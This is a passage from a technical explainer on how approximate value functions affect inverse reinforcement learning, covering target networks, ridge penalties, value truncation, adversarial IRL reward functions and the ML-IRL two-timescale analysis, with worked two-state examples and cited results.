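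With periodic copying, w̄ stays fixed while the critic makes m updates, so the critic is solving an ordinary regression problem with fixed targets. The algorithm then copies w into w̄, and the next regression begins. Each period therefore performs approximately one sweep of value iteration, followed by a projection onto the functions the critic can represent.

The alternative is to average, with a small rate τ (no longer the stopping tolerance), after every update:

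w̄ ← (1 − τ)w̄ + τw

Neither version changes the solution. Once the values stop changing, w equals w̄ and satisfies the same equation as it would without a target network. The target network therefore does not remove any bias the critic has at that solution.

In the two-state example, a target network does not stop the growth either. When the critic fits only the first state, each sufficiently long period between target copies still multiplies w by 1.8. With β = 0.1, ten updates multiply w by 1.52 if the target is frozen and by 2.16 if it is not. After 100 updates, the factors are 1.80 and about 2,200. With target averaging, w grows by a fraction of about 0.8τ per update when τ is small. Van Hasselt and colleagues also observed that target copying slowed the divergence in the original example but did not prevent it.

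A target network can help a slightly richer critic, in which the second state has an extra weight u, so that its value is 2w + u. This critic can represent any pair of values. When it is trained equally on both states, ordinary bootstrapping with β = 0.1 still diverges in growing oscillations, because each update to the first state changes the second state's value before the second state's own updates correct it. With a target network, training still fails to converge if the weights are copied every nine updates or more often, but it converges if they are copied every ten updates or less often. With long periods, each regression finishes and the error shrinks to 0.9 times its previous size per copy, exactly as in a table.

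Lee (2026), in *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning*, proves a general version of this for linear critics. Periodic copying ranges from ordinary Q-learning, with m = 1, to a complete regression for each copy. If the complete regressions converge under every possible sequence of greedy policies, and the critic's step size is within a stated range, then Q-learning converges to the exact solution with any sufficiently long copying period or any sufficiently small averaging rate. This result holds without an added penalty or bias.

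The condition on complete regressions is strict, and the single-weight example violates it. Lee also notes that complete regressions can diverge in problems where ordinary Q-learning converges, so updating the target less often is not always safer. Stability follows no simple order at update periods between these extremes.

For neural networks, Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023), in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, attribute the benefit of target networks to better conditioning. A poorly conditioned update moves some combinations of weights much faster than others, as in the critic with the extra weight u. The paper proves convergence with nonlinear critics and off-policy data under regularity conditions, provided the target's update frequency is well tuned. A learned reward keeps changing the policy and the data, so a frequency tuned at one stage may not suit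 the next.

### Ridge penalties and the values they produce

Theorists have obtained stronger guarantees by combining target networks with a second device. One is a ridge penalty, which pulls the weights towards zero and is essentially the weight decay that is common in deep learning. With a penalty of strength η, the critic's solution satisfies

(A + ηI)w = b

This solution is called a regularised fixed point. In the two-state example with updates only to the first state, A is −0.8, so any η above 0.8 makes the critic converge.

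When all rewards are zero, convergence to w = 0 is also the right answer. With other rewards it can be badly wrong. Let the first state pay −4θ and the second pay θ at every step. The exact values are 5θ and 10θ, which the critic can represent with w = 5θ. But b is now −4θ, and with η = 1 the critic converges to

w = −4θ / (1 − 0.8) = −20θ

A larger penalty brings w closer to zero, but it has the wrong sign for every η above 0.8.

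The outer loop then fails even though the critic converges. Suppose the agent chooses between stopping and going to the first state, and the expert again goes 90% of the time. Each decision to go is worth 4.5θ in discounted reward, so the reward update is 4.5 × (0.9 − p), where p is the learner's probability of going. For any positive θ, the critic values going below stopping, so p is below one half. Starting from θ = 0, the update is therefore always positive and θ rises without limit.

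Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, prove that a linear critic with a ridge penalty and an averaged target network converges to the regularised fixed point. Their theorem for a fixed policy assumes linearly independent features and a data-collecting policy that keeps returning to every state and action. The target must move on a slower timescale than the critic. The target's update also keeps its weights, and the copy of the critic's weights that it averages in, within large fixed bounds, but the critic's own update has no such bound. The features must also be small relative to √η. In the two-state example with equal sampling, this requires η above about 2.0, although 0.2 is enough in practice.

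Their second theorem covers Q-learning, where the policy changes with the values. The data may come from a policy that also changes and need not resemble the greedy one. For a fixed policy, a large enough ridge penalty would ensure convergence without a target network. But in Q-learning, the greedy policy depends on the weights being trained, and nobody has shown how to choose η so that the update is stable. Freezing the target removes that dependence from the critic's regression, and the penalty then keeps the sequence of regressions from diverging.

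The penalty does limit how inaccurate the values can be. Zhang, Yao and Whiteson bound the distance between the regularised values and the true ones, whereas the unregularised fixed point can be arbitrarily far from them when the distribution of states in the data differs from the policy's. In their example, a two-state problem by Kolter, the unregularised error grows without limit as one state's share of the data approaches about 0.71, much as the value of staying did when A approached zero. A penalty of 0.01 still leaves a spike in the error, but penalties of 0.02 and 0.03 remove it. However, the bound grows with η and becomes very large when some states are rare in the data.

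The penalty biases the fitted reward even when the critic doesn't need it. If V(s1) in the running example has its own weight and receives all the updates, a penalty of η = 0.01 lowers it from 10θ to 9.09θ, which makes the fitted θ 10% too high. If s1 supplies only a tenth of the data, the same penalty lowers V(s1) to 5θ and doubles the fitted reward. The penalty acts like a shorter planning horizon, with a stronger effect in rarely visited states.

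Chen, Clarke and Maguluri (2022) make this their main criticism of the ridge approach in *Target Network and Truncation Overcome the Deadly Triad in Q-Learning*. They argue that it converges by implicitly solving a problem with a much smaller discount factor, and they point out that it misses the correct values even when the values are stored in a table. In the last calculation, the effective discount factor is 0.82 instead of 0.9.

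A different penalty appears in offline inverse reinforcement learning, where the learner cannot collect new transitions to correct its critic. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a maximum-likelihood method for this setting whose inner loop penalises high values outside the dataset. According to the note, the penalty is useful because the critic has no other protection against extrapolating wildly there. But the outer loop will tend to compensate for any values that the penalty makes too low, as it does with the ridge penalty.

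### Truncating the target values

Chen, Clarke and Maguluri use truncation instead of a penalty. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no correct value can exceed 1/(1 − γ), so they clip the target network's values to that magnitude before using them. "Truncation" here refers to this clipping, not to stopping the inner loop early.

They first show that a target network alone does not prevent divergence. In their example, action 1 always leads to state 1 and action 2 to state 2. A single weight w gives the four state-action pairs values of w, 2w, 2w and 4w, and the rewards are 1, 2, 2 and 4. For positive w, a complete regression replaces w with 1 + 1.2γw. At γ = 0.9 the factor multiplying w is 1.08, so w grows without bound. The fixed-point equation has no solution at this discount factor, so a better optimiser would not help.

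With truncation, they prove a bound on the expected largest error in the Q-values after T target copies. It has four parts:

- an initial error that shrinks as γ^T
- a bias from ending each regression too soon
- a sampling error that depends on the critic's step size
- the worst error in representing one Bellman backup, divided by 1 − γ

The theorem requires a linear critic and a fixed data-collecting policy that tries every action and eventually reaches every state. The data need not resemble what the greedy policy would collect. With a tabular critic, the last part is zero.

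Bounded values can still be poor. Dividing the rewards in their example by 4 puts them in the theorem's range, and the values are then clipped at 10. The iteration converges to w = 3.07. The resulting greedy policy always takes action 2, which is optimal, as Chen, Clarke and Maguluri observe for their version. The result is much worse for a softmax agent. In state 1, the true advantage of action 2 is 0.70, so (ignoring entropy) the agent should choose it 67% of the time. The critic's estimate of the advantage is 3.07, which raises the probability to 96%. A reward fitted through this critic would have to compensate for the difference.

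Inverse reinforcement learning also lacks the known reward range used to set the clipping level. If a programmer clips V(s1) at 2 in the running example, the learner can never go more than 86% of the time, so the reward update never falls below 0.38 and θ rises without limit. The clipping level must be above 2.44, the value of V(s1) that the expert's behaviour requires. The level could follow the current reward, through the same formula as the alarm for soft divergence, but then it would no longer impose a fixed limit on the values. Both papers' theorems assume a fixed reward, so they apply to a single inner loop and do not cover its interaction with the outer loop.

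### The cost of a slow target under a learned reward

A target network also slows the critic's response to new rewards. Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer (2026), in *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a trade-off between stability and recency that exists even when the reward is fixed. Van Hasselt and colleagues copied their target every 10,000 frames. At γ = 0.99, a tenfold reduction in error takes about 230 sweeps. If each copy amounts to one sweep, that is 2.3 million frames, or more than a tenth of each run.

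The running example shows what happens when the reward moves too. As in the earlier lag calculation, x is the deviation of θ from 0.244 and y the deviation of V(s1) from 2.441, and one backup and one reward step of size α happen simultaneously. Now let the policy use a value that moves only a fraction τ of the way to each backup:

new y = y + τ(x − 0.1y)

new x = x − 0.729α y

The product of the two growth factors is 1 − τ(0.1 − 0.729α), which is below 1 when α is below 0.137, whatever the value of τ. Averaging therefore leaves the stable range of reward steps unchanged. However, a smaller τ slows the damping proportionally and makes oscillation harder to avoid, because the deviations stop oscillating only if α is below about 0.0034τ.

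| Averaging rate τ | Largest stable α | Reward steps for a tenfold reduction at α = 0.1 | Largest α without oscillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no averaging) | 0.137 | 168 | 0.0034 |
| 0.1 | 0.137 | 1,700 | 0.00034 |
| 0.005 | 0.137 | 34,000 | 0.000017 |

Slower reward updates help only up to a point. A tenfold reduction takes at least about 46/τ steps for any value of α, or about 9,200 steps for τ = 0.005, a common default in soft actor-critic.

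In soft actor-critic, however, the policy follows the online critic, and only the bootstrapping targets come from the averaged copy. This produces a different error, because the online value is V = θ + 0.9V̄, where V̄ is the copy's value. The policy therefore reflects a new reward at the current step immediately, but not the same reward at future steps. While V̄ is near zero, the outer loop has the same problem as with one sweep in the section on early stopping, where the fitted reward was ten times too large.

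In a run with τ = 0.005 and α = 0.05 that starts from zero and updates the critic before the reward, the learner goes 90% of the time after 54 reward steps, as the expert does. But θ is then 2.06, more than eight times the correct value of 0.244. It falls back as V̄ catches up, but takes roughly 900 more steps to come within 0.01 of the correct value. Throughout that time the learner goes between 90% and about 92% of the time. Because θ drifts slowly without oscillating and the behaviour looks right, the programmer might not notice the error.

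The difference between the two networks can be used to estimate the online critic's error. In this example the error is nine times the difference between V and V̄, or γ/(1 − γ) times for a discount factor γ. When θ peaks, V is 2.44 and V̄ is 0.43, so the error is 18. This rule is exact only for a state like s1 and an online critic that has fitted its targets, but a persistent difference between the networks always means that the values have not settled. If the critic is itself biased, the networks can agree on wrong values.

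Pleiss and colleagues concentrate training on transitions where the online and target networks' estimates agree, and they report a median gain of 38% in peak score on a set of ten Atari games. Under a learned reward, the estimates would presumably disagree most where the reward has just changed, so the method might neglect the transitions that the critic most needs to be retrained on.

The direct remedy is to make many critic updates for each reward step. If the online critic fits its targets closely, N updates with a fixed reward multiply the target network's error by about exp(−(1 − γ)τN). With τ = 0.005 and N = 10,000, less than 1% of the error remains at γ = 0.9, but 61% remains at γ = 0.99. Reducing it to 1% at γ = 0.99 would take about 92,000 critic updates per reward step.

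## Approximate values inside adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Running tens of thousands of critic updates for every reward step is impractical for most practitioners. Adversarial methods avoid this by training the policy only briefly on the current reward. They then train a classifier to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's, and derive the next reward from the classifier. Value errors therefore affect the reward in a different way, because the partly trained policy generates the data that the classifier learns from.

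### The policy as a sampling distribution

*Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016), an important forerunner of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, has no explicit classifier. It starts from a form of the maximum-entropy model in which a whole trajectory has probability exp(total reward)/Z, where the normalising constant Z is the sum of exp(total reward) over all possible trajectories. In the running example, going is worth 9θ and stopping is worth 0, so Z = 1 + exp(9θ), and log Z is the soft value of s0. Estimating Z therefore takes the place of estimating a value function.

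A robot has too many possible trajectories to sum over when computing the partition function Z. Guided cost learning instead samples trajectories from the current policy and gives each an importance weight, exp(total reward) divided by the policy's probability of producing it. The average weight is an unbiased estimate of Z for any policy that gives every trajectory a nonzero probability, so in principle the policy no longer has to be optimal for the current reward.

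In practice a poor policy makes the weights unreliable. At θ = 0.244, Z is 10. If the learner goes 90% of the time, every trajectory has weight 10 and a single sample gives Z exactly. If it goes half the time, the weights are 18 for trajectories that go and 2 for those that don't. If it goes 1% of the time, they are 900 and 1.01, and a batch of 20 trajectories has an 82% chance of containing none that go. Such a batch gives an estimate of 1.01 for Z and a reward update of 8.1, when the correct update is 0. A batch with one trajectory that goes gives an update of −0.7, and the average over all batches is about 6.5.

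Long trajectories make this much worse. If a trajectory contains ten independent decisions that should each be split 90/10, but the learner splits them 50/50, a thousand sampled trajectories carry about as much information as seven from the correct distribution.

The missing trajectories also remove any limit on the reward. In a batch where the learner never goes, the estimated log-likelihood is 8.1θ minus a constant, which increases without bound as θ grows. Finn and colleagues report that with small batches their objective frequently became unbounded until they added expert demonstrations to the learner's samples. They also limited the size of each policy update, partly to keep the policy from overfitting to poor early rewards.

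### A classifier with a reward term and a shaping term

*A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) showed that guided cost learning is equivalent to a particular generative adversarial network. In such a network, a generator produces samples and a discriminator learns to tell them from real data. Here the policy is the generator, and the discriminator's formula contains the policy's known probabilities, so the discriminator has to learn only the reward and Z. The best values of both do not depend on the policy, which the paper suggests may make training much more stable.

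Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that classifying whole trajectories worked on only the simplest of four benchmark tasks. Their own method, known as AIRL, classifies single transitions:

D(s, a, s′) = exp f / (exp f + π(a|s))

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

D is the estimated probability that a transition came from the expert. g is the learned reward, and h enters as reward shaping. The policy trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π, so the policy maximises f plus entropy.

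Once the learner matches the expert, no classifier can do better than D = ½ everywhere. Then exp f = π, and f = log π = Q − V, the advantage of the action. If the environment is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state,

Q(s, a) − V(s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

This has the same form as f, with g = r and h = V. Fu and colleagues prove that this solution is unique up to added constants if the transitions link the states closely enough. In the running example, g(s1) = 0.244 and h(s1) = 2.44.

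The argument depends on a fully trained policy. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, it requires the learner's occupancy measure to equal the expert's and the classifier to be flexible enough to reach its optimum. During training, a good classifier is also not enough to establish the link to maximum likelihood. *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (2024) proves that the classifier's update is equivalent to the likelihood update if f and π are the soft-optimal advantage and policy for the current reward.

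A short calculation shows where the error goes when the policy is half trained. A perfect classifier gives each state-action pair odds of d_E/d_π, the ratio of the expert's occupancy to the learner's. Solving the formula for f gives

f = log π_E(a|s) + log( d_E(s) / d_π(s) )

The learner's action probabilities have cancelled, but its state frequencies have not. One solution is h = V, the expert's value function, and

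g(s) = r(s) + log( d_E(s) / d_π(s) )

The learner's failure to visit the right states changes the reward term. If the learner visits a state half as often as the expert does, that state gets an extra reward of log 2 at every step.

A poorly trained h causes a different error, since h is trained only through classification and nothing forces it to satisfy a Bellman equation. If h stayed at zero in the running example, g would have to represent both the reward and the shaping term. Training could then settle only at θ = 0.141, where the learner goes 78% of the time.

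### One round in the running example

Suppose θ = 0, V(s1) = 0 and the learner goes half the time. One round of training has five steps.

1. **Classifier update.** The expert is in s1 1.8 times as often as the learner, and in the zero-reward state 0.2 times as often. The classifier's first gradient for θ is 1.8, half the likelihood gradient of 3.6, but it keeps training on the same data until it fits these ratios.
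2. **Reward change.** The extra reward is log 1.8 = 0.59 in s1 and log 0.2 = −1.61 in the other state. The example fixes the second state's reward at zero, so θ takes up the whole difference and becomes 0.24 + 0.59 + 1.61 = 2.44, ten times the correct value.
3. **Critic update.** The critic makes one backup. Its target contains the old value of s1, which is zero, so V(s1) = 2.44 instead of the exact 24.4.
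4. **Policy update.** The log-odds of going are 0.9 × 2.44 = 2.20, so the learner goes 90% of the time.
5. **New data.** The learner's behaviour now matches the expert's.

Stopping training here would give a perfect imitator but a reward ten times too large, as with one sweep from zero in the section on early stopping. In the second round, the classifier cannot separate the two sets of data, θ falls to 0.244, and the next backup leaves V(s1) at 2.44, so the policy, reward and value are now all correct.

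### The same game with exact values

If the critic solved the inner problem exactly in step 3, training would fail. V(s1) would be 24.4, and the learner would almost always go. The expert would then be in the zero-reward state far more often than the learner, and a perfect classifier would set θ to −19.5, then to 178 in the next round. Each round would multiply the error in θ by −9, even though the values are exact.

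This instability comes from two players who each respond fully to the other's last move. It disappears if the classifier moves θ only a fraction κ of the way to its best fit. With exact values, the error in θ is then multiplied by 1 − κ/(1 − γ) per round, so κ must be below 2(1 − γ). A less thorough critic allows larger moves:

| Critic sweeps per round | Largest stable κ |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 1 (complete fit) |
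| 5 | 0.60 |
| 22 | 0.24 |
| Exact solution | 0.20 |

Researchers disagree about what causes the instability. *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, attributes it to adversarial methods not fully solving the inner problem. Chen and colleagues, in their paper on trust region reward optimization, attribute it to the minimax structure itself, even when the policy is nearly a best response. Their comparison is theoretical and assumes exact policies. In the adversarial algorithm they describe, the reward player fully maximises the gap between the expert's and learner's returns. In the running example, that gap is (8.1 − 9p)θ plus terms without θ. If θ must lie between −1 and 1, it jumps between those limits forever. With the same exact policies, taking a single small gradient step per round converges.

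The running example supports Chen and colleagues only for large reward steps. The critics in the table lag but have no lasting bias, so the example doesn't show that value errors are harmless.

### Replay data and the end of an episode

Early adversarial methods discarded their data after each policy update. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* reused old data, which cut the number of environment interactions by a factor of 10 on average. After each episode, it updates the classifier once per time step of the episode, then makes the same number of actor-critic updates. With a target averaging rate of 0.005 and γ = 0.99, the formula in the previous section implies that a thousand critic updates would leave about 95% of the target network's error, so the method is far from computing exact best responses.

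Reusing data also makes the classifier's task too easy. When *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trained the AIRL classifier on replayed data, the classifier could separate expert from learner within a few updates. Both methods add a gradient penalty, which discourages sharp changes in the classifier's output between similar inputs.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* also identified an error that neither better values nor a better classifier would fix. Many implementations give zero reward after an episode ends, and a common reward during the episode is −log(1 − D), which is never negative. Suppose an expert walks from A to B to a goal, while the learner walks from A to B, back to A, to B again and then to the goal. A perfect classifier gives D = ½ for A to B, ⅔ for the step to the goal and 0 for the step back, so the rewards are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. At γ = 0.99, the discounted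 return is 1.78 for the expert's path and 2.44 for the detour.

AIRL's reward can be positive or negative, but it is biased towards negative values early in training, when the classifier easily recognises the learner. Agents then often end episodes early to avoid further penalties. The remedy is to treat the end of an episode as an absorbing state, like s1, and to learn a reward for it. On two robot-arm tasks with 600 human demonstrations, an agent with this change quickly learned to imitate, while one without it failed completely.

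The absorbing state's value can be computed by bootstrapping or with the exact formula r/(1 − γ), which was much less stable in practice. The paper doesn't explain why, but the running example suggests a reason. At γ = 0.99, the formula multiplies every fluctuation in the classifier's reward by 100 and passes it on to the value immediately, whereas bootstrapping passes it on slowly.

A control experiment in the same paper shows that a good score can be weak evidence about a learned reward. A classifier frozen at D = ½ gives a reward of 0.69 for every step survived. On Hopper, the one-legged robot, this constant reward alone produced a return of around 1,000, which is about a third of the expert's and more than direct imitation achieved.

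### An ablation with half a million agents

In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained over 500,000 agents on ten continuous-control tasks and varied more than 50 design choices together, mostly at random. They scored each agent by its average true return during training, so their results measure how well and how quickly agents learned to imitate, not how accurate the learned reward was.

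Larger critics performed significantly better, while the size of the policy network mattered little. The discount factor was among the most important settings, and values from 0.97 to 0.99 worked well on all tasks. These results are what one would expect if value errors hurt performance, although larger critics may help just as much when the reward is fixed.

AIRL's two additions to the classifier did not improve imitation. The shaping term h made little difference, which is unsurprising for classifiers that also take actions as input, because they can represent the whole advantage without it. Including log π hurt performance, mainly with soft actor-critic. Orsini and colleagues attribute this to soft actor-critic being off-policy. The formula assumes that the learner's transitions came from the current policy, but replayed transitions came from earlier policies. Orsini and colleagues add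 that both terms were designed to recover transferable rewards, and they did not test transfer.

For classifiers without regularisation inside the network, the best learning rate was sometimes 10⁻⁶, over a hundred times lower than the best rate for the agent. With spectral normalisation, dropout, weight decay or a gradient penalty, the classifier's learning rate mattered much less. Orsini and colleagues therefore suspect that the low rate acts as regularisation. The low rate also resembles the small κ that a well-trained critic requires, but their evidence fits the regularisation explanation at least as well. On the four easiest tasks, excellent results were possible with no explicit regularisation.

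### Stabilising methods since 2025

Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, kept the classifier but changed the function that turns its output into a reward. They had a language model propose and combine such functions, trained a policy with each, and kept the functions whose policies behaved most like the expert. The discovered function outperformed four human-designed ones on tasks not used in the search, tested with 16 random seeds. They also report more stable training.

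The running example shows how much this function can matter. For the learner that goes half the time, the four older functions turn the same perfect classifier into these rewards:

| Reward function | Reward in s1 | Reward in the other state | Total advantage of going |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL: log D − log(1 − D) | 0.59 | −1.61 | 22.0 |
| GAIL: −log(1 − D) | 1.03 | 0.18 | 8.5 |
| GAIL-heuristic: log D | −0.44 | −1.79 | 13.5 |
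| FAIRL: −x exp(x), where x is the AIRL reward | −1.06 | 0.32 | −13.8 |

The expert's log-odds are only 2.2, so an exact softmax learner would overshoot with any of the first three functions, though least with GAIL's. With FAIRL's, it would almost always stop. FAIRL's function penalises the learner where the expert visits far more often than the learner does, and Orsini and colleagues found that it performed much worse than the others. The choice of function therefore changes how strongly the players react to each other, even if the classifier and critic are perfect.

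Sen and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Enabling Off-Policy Imitation Learning with Deep Actor-Critic Stabilization*, attribute the instability to the interaction of three networks: the policy, the critic and the classifier. They argue that this interaction forces methods such as GAIL to take small policy steps and therefore use more data. Their algorithm merges the classifier's role into the value function and uses two Q-networks for stability. It needs fewer samples to match the expert, but it also replaces on-policy with off-policy learning, so the gain cannot be attributed to any one change.

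Adversarial training also remains unstable without a critic. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learns a reward for each token of a language model's reasoning. It updates the policy with GRPO, which normally compares several sampled answers to the same question instead of training a critic. The method still needs three stabilisers: stored examples from earlier rounds, several classifier updates per policy update, and a limit on the size of each token's reward. According to the paper, a single classifier update per round leaves the classifier undertrained and the reward noisy. The running example has the opposite problem, because its classifier fits too completely.

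### Experiments that separate the two causes

The cleanest way to test whether value error causes instability is to train on a problem small enough to solve exactly, once with soft value iteration and once with the approximate critic, using the same classifier, schedule and demonstrations. Value error is the cause if only the run with the approximate critic is unstable, while any instability in the exact run comes from the adversarial game or the classifier.

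Fu and colleagues tested AIRL with soft value iteration on random decision processes with 16 states and 4 actions, and it recovered the true state-only reward. Adversarial training can therefore converge when the values are nearly exact. For continuous tasks, they replaced value iteration with a policy-gradient algorithm. In one of these tasks, which used a simulated four-legged robot with two disabled legs, agents retrained on the learned reward scored 130, compared with 316 for the true reward. These tasks differ too much from the small decision processes to attribute the lower score to the critic.

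For larger problems, a researcher can vary the number of critic and policy updates between classifier updates. If more updates make the reward swing less, critic error was probably the cause. If the swings grow, as expected from the table of stable κ when the classifier fits its data closely, the adversarial game is the likelier cause. Orsini and colleagues changed the same ratio by doubling the number of classifier batches, which slightly improved scores on the robot-hand tasks, but scores alone cannot show whether the reward was more stable.

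The classifier can also be unstable by itself. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) tested this in a method for training simulated characters, pausing the policy while continuing to train the classifier. The rewards still varied widely. Because the learner's behaviour was fixed, neither the critic nor the policy's responses could have caused this. In the running example, θ would settle at 2.44 under this test. If the expert's and learner's data do not overlap at all, however, the best-fitting reward is infinite, so the learned reward never settles.

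Pretraining the critic and the classifier one at a time is another way to separate their effects. Orsini and colleagues started some agents from a direct copy of the expert's policy and usually saw them deteriorate quickly. They attribute this to the randomly initialised critic and classifier, but both were untrained, so the experiment doesn't show which caused the decline. In the running example, a learner that starts at 90% with the correct reward and an untrained critic drops to 55% after one backup. With a correct critic and a reward of zero, it drops only to 88%.

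## Single-loop algorithms with separate step sizes

Zeng and colleagues' 2022 algorithm, ML-IRL (maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning), changes the reward before the policy has finished adapting, as the adversarial methods do. Unlike them, it has no classifier and updates the reward in small steps along the likelihood gradient. This makes it possible to prove that the policy keeps up with the changing reward, provided that the values are accurate.

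### One iteration of ML-IRL

Iteration k starts with a policy π_k and reward parameters θ_k, and has four steps:

1. Compute the soft Q-function of π_k under the current reward.
2. Take the softmax of those Q-values as the new policy π_{k+1}.
3. Sample one expert trajectory from the demonstrations and one learner trajectory from π_{k+1}.
4. Add up γ^t ∇r along each trajectory, subtract the learner's total from the expert's to get g_k, and set θ_{k+1} = θ_k + αg_k.

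Policy lag occurs in the variant of the running example with repeated decisions, but not in the original, because the original's only decision comes before s1. In the variant, the agent in s1 chooses at every step between staying, which gives a reward of θ, and leaving for the zero-reward state. The expert stays 90% of the time, and the correct θ is 0.125.

Suppose the agent starts in s1 with θ = 0 and a 50/50 policy. The value of s1 is then 1.26, all of it from entropy, so staying has Q = 0.9 × 1.26 = 1.13 and leaving has Q = 0. The new policy stays 75.7% of the time. The exact solution for θ = 0 stays 83.5% of the time because it accounts for the agent staying more often later. A policy that stays with probability p has an expected discounted number of stays of p/(1 − 0.9p), which is 4.74 for the expert and 2.37 for this learner. The update is the difference, also 2.37, while the true gradient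 is 1.38.

With α = 0.05, and with averages in place of single sampled trajectories, the first four iterations are:

| Iteration | θ | Learner stays | Exact policy for θ stays | Update used | True gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 75.7% | 83.5% | 2.37 | 1.38 |
| 1 | 0.118 | 87.4% | 89.7% | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.150 | 90.9% | 91.2% | −0.26 | −0.35 |
| 3 | 0.137 | 90.6% | 90.6% | −0.16 | −0.17 |

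The policy's lag makes θ overshoot by 20%, but θ is back to 0.126 after five reward steps. The lag shrinks much faster than the guaranteed factor of γ per iteration. By the envelope theorem, a slightly wrong policy has an almost correct value, so the softmax of that value is almost the optimal policy.

Most of the computation is in step 1. Evaluating a policy means solving a system of linear equations if the values are stored in a table, or training a critic to convergence if they are represented by a network. ML-IRL is therefore a single loop only if this evaluation counts as one operation.

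Single trajectories also make the update very noisy. At the correct θ, the update's standard deviation is 4.3, so with α = 0.05 a typical step moves θ by 0.21, which is more than the value of θ. The reward step therefore has to be small because of both the noise and the lag.

### The two-timescale remedy

Zeng and colleagues warn that the single loop may be unstable because the inner loop's policy could remain far from optimal and bias the reward gradient.

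Their remedy is two-timescale stochastic approximation, in which the inner variable converges faster than the outer one moves. The policy update in ML-IRL has no step size to adjust. It is fast because each iteration shrinks the value error to at most γ times its previous size when the reward is fixed. The reward is slow because its step size is

α = α₀ / K^σ

where K is the planned number of iterations, α₀ is a positive constant and σ is between 0 and 1. A longer run uses smaller steps. The tracking error levels off at a height proportional to α, as the recursion in the section on lag implies, so it also shrinks in longer runs.

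The theorem has two assumptions. Under every policy, the agent must be able to reach every state from every other, without cycling through them at fixed intervals. The reward's gradient must also have bounded length and change smoothly with θ:

‖∇r_θ‖ ≤ L_r and ‖∇r_θ₁ − ∇r_θ₂‖ ≤ L_g ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖

Then the averages over K iterations satisfy

policy error = O(K⁻¹) + O(K^−σ)

squared reward gradient = O(K^−σ) + O(K^(σ−1)) + O(K⁻¹)

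Here O(·) hides constant factors, and the policy error is the largest error in the log-probability of any action. The K⁻¹ terms come from the initial policy, whose influence fades. The K^−σ terms are proportional to the reward step size. They account for the policy's lag behind the reward and, in the gradient bound, the effects of noisy steps and overshooting.

The K^(σ−1) term reflects how far K steps can move the reward. If the average squared gradient were G, K steps of size α would raise the likelihood by roughly KαG. The likelihood can rise only by a finite amount, so G can be at most that amount divided by Kα. Small steps therefore reduce the lag but slow the rise in likelihood. For K = 10,000 and σ = 1/4, the lag term is 0.1 and the K^(σ−1) term is 0.001, ignoring constants. At σ = 3/4 these values are swapped. Both terms are 0.01 at σ = 1/2, which gives the smallest total for large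 K. Reducing the average squared gradient to ε then takes on the order of ε⁻² iterations, so halving ε takes four times as many.

The constants are large. For γ = 0.9 and L_r = 1, the bound on the tracking error levels off at 4,000α. With α₀ = 1 and σ = 1/2, lowering that level to 0.1 would take 1.6 billion reward steps. Since K determines α in advance, the theorem does not cover continuing a run past K steps with the same step size. It also bounds an average over all iterations, so it does not guarantee that the last reward is good.

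Their own reward networks do not meet the smoothness condition. They use rectified linear units (ReLU), which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise. The gradient of such a network jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. A smooth activation function and a limit on the weights would fix this, but the requirement for exact values would remain.

### Imitation and transfer scores

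Zeng and colleagues tested ML-IRL on five simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. One version of ML-IRL learned a reward for states and the other a reward for state-action pairs. The baselines included GAIL, the adversarial imitation method, and f-IRL, which adjusts a state-only reward until the learner visits the same states as the expert. Each method learned from one expert trajectory and used soft actor-critic as its reinforcement learning algorithm. The scores are true returns averaged over six random seeds.

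| Task | GAIL | f-IRL | ML-IRL, state reward | ML-IRL, state-action reward | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,816 | 3,075 | 3,090 | 3,122 | 3,593 |
| Half-Cheetah | 3,302 | 4,376 | 4,473 | 4,087 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 1,113 | 4,464 | 4,380 | 4,505 | 5,344 |
| Ant | 1,154 | 4,572 | 4,675 | 4,984 | 5,926 |
| Humanoid | 3,016 | 5,244 | 5,390 | 5,241 | 5,351 |

The better version of ML-IRL beat f-IRL on every task, but usually by less than the spread between seeds. On Hopper, ML-IRL with the state reward led by 15 points, while f-IRL's spread was 237. The small margins are unsurprising because f-IRL also learns an explicit reward and alternates policy and reward updates, although without a convergence proof. Zeng and colleagues left AIRL out of this comparison because it performed poorly despite a lot of tuning.

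More demonstrations did not close the gap to the expert. On Hopper, the state-action version scored 3,122 with one trajectory, 3,200 with five and 2,943 with ten. The shortfall therefore probably comes from optimisation rather than a lack of data. Errors in the critic may be one cause, but distinguishing them from other limits of soft actor-critic would require a control run on the true reward.

In the transfer experiment on the robot with two disabled legs, described earlier, the frozen rewards from ML-IRL, f-IRL and AIRL gave scores of 188, 156 and 130. Zeng and colleagues also trained each method directly on the disabled robot, using demonstrations from the intact one, and the scores were 222, 189 and −5. ML-IRL and f-IRL did better when the reward could keep changing along with the policy. These gains would be expected if errors in the reward and the critic had been cancelling each other,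 but they could also come from the reward adapting to the new dynamics.

### What the experiments ran

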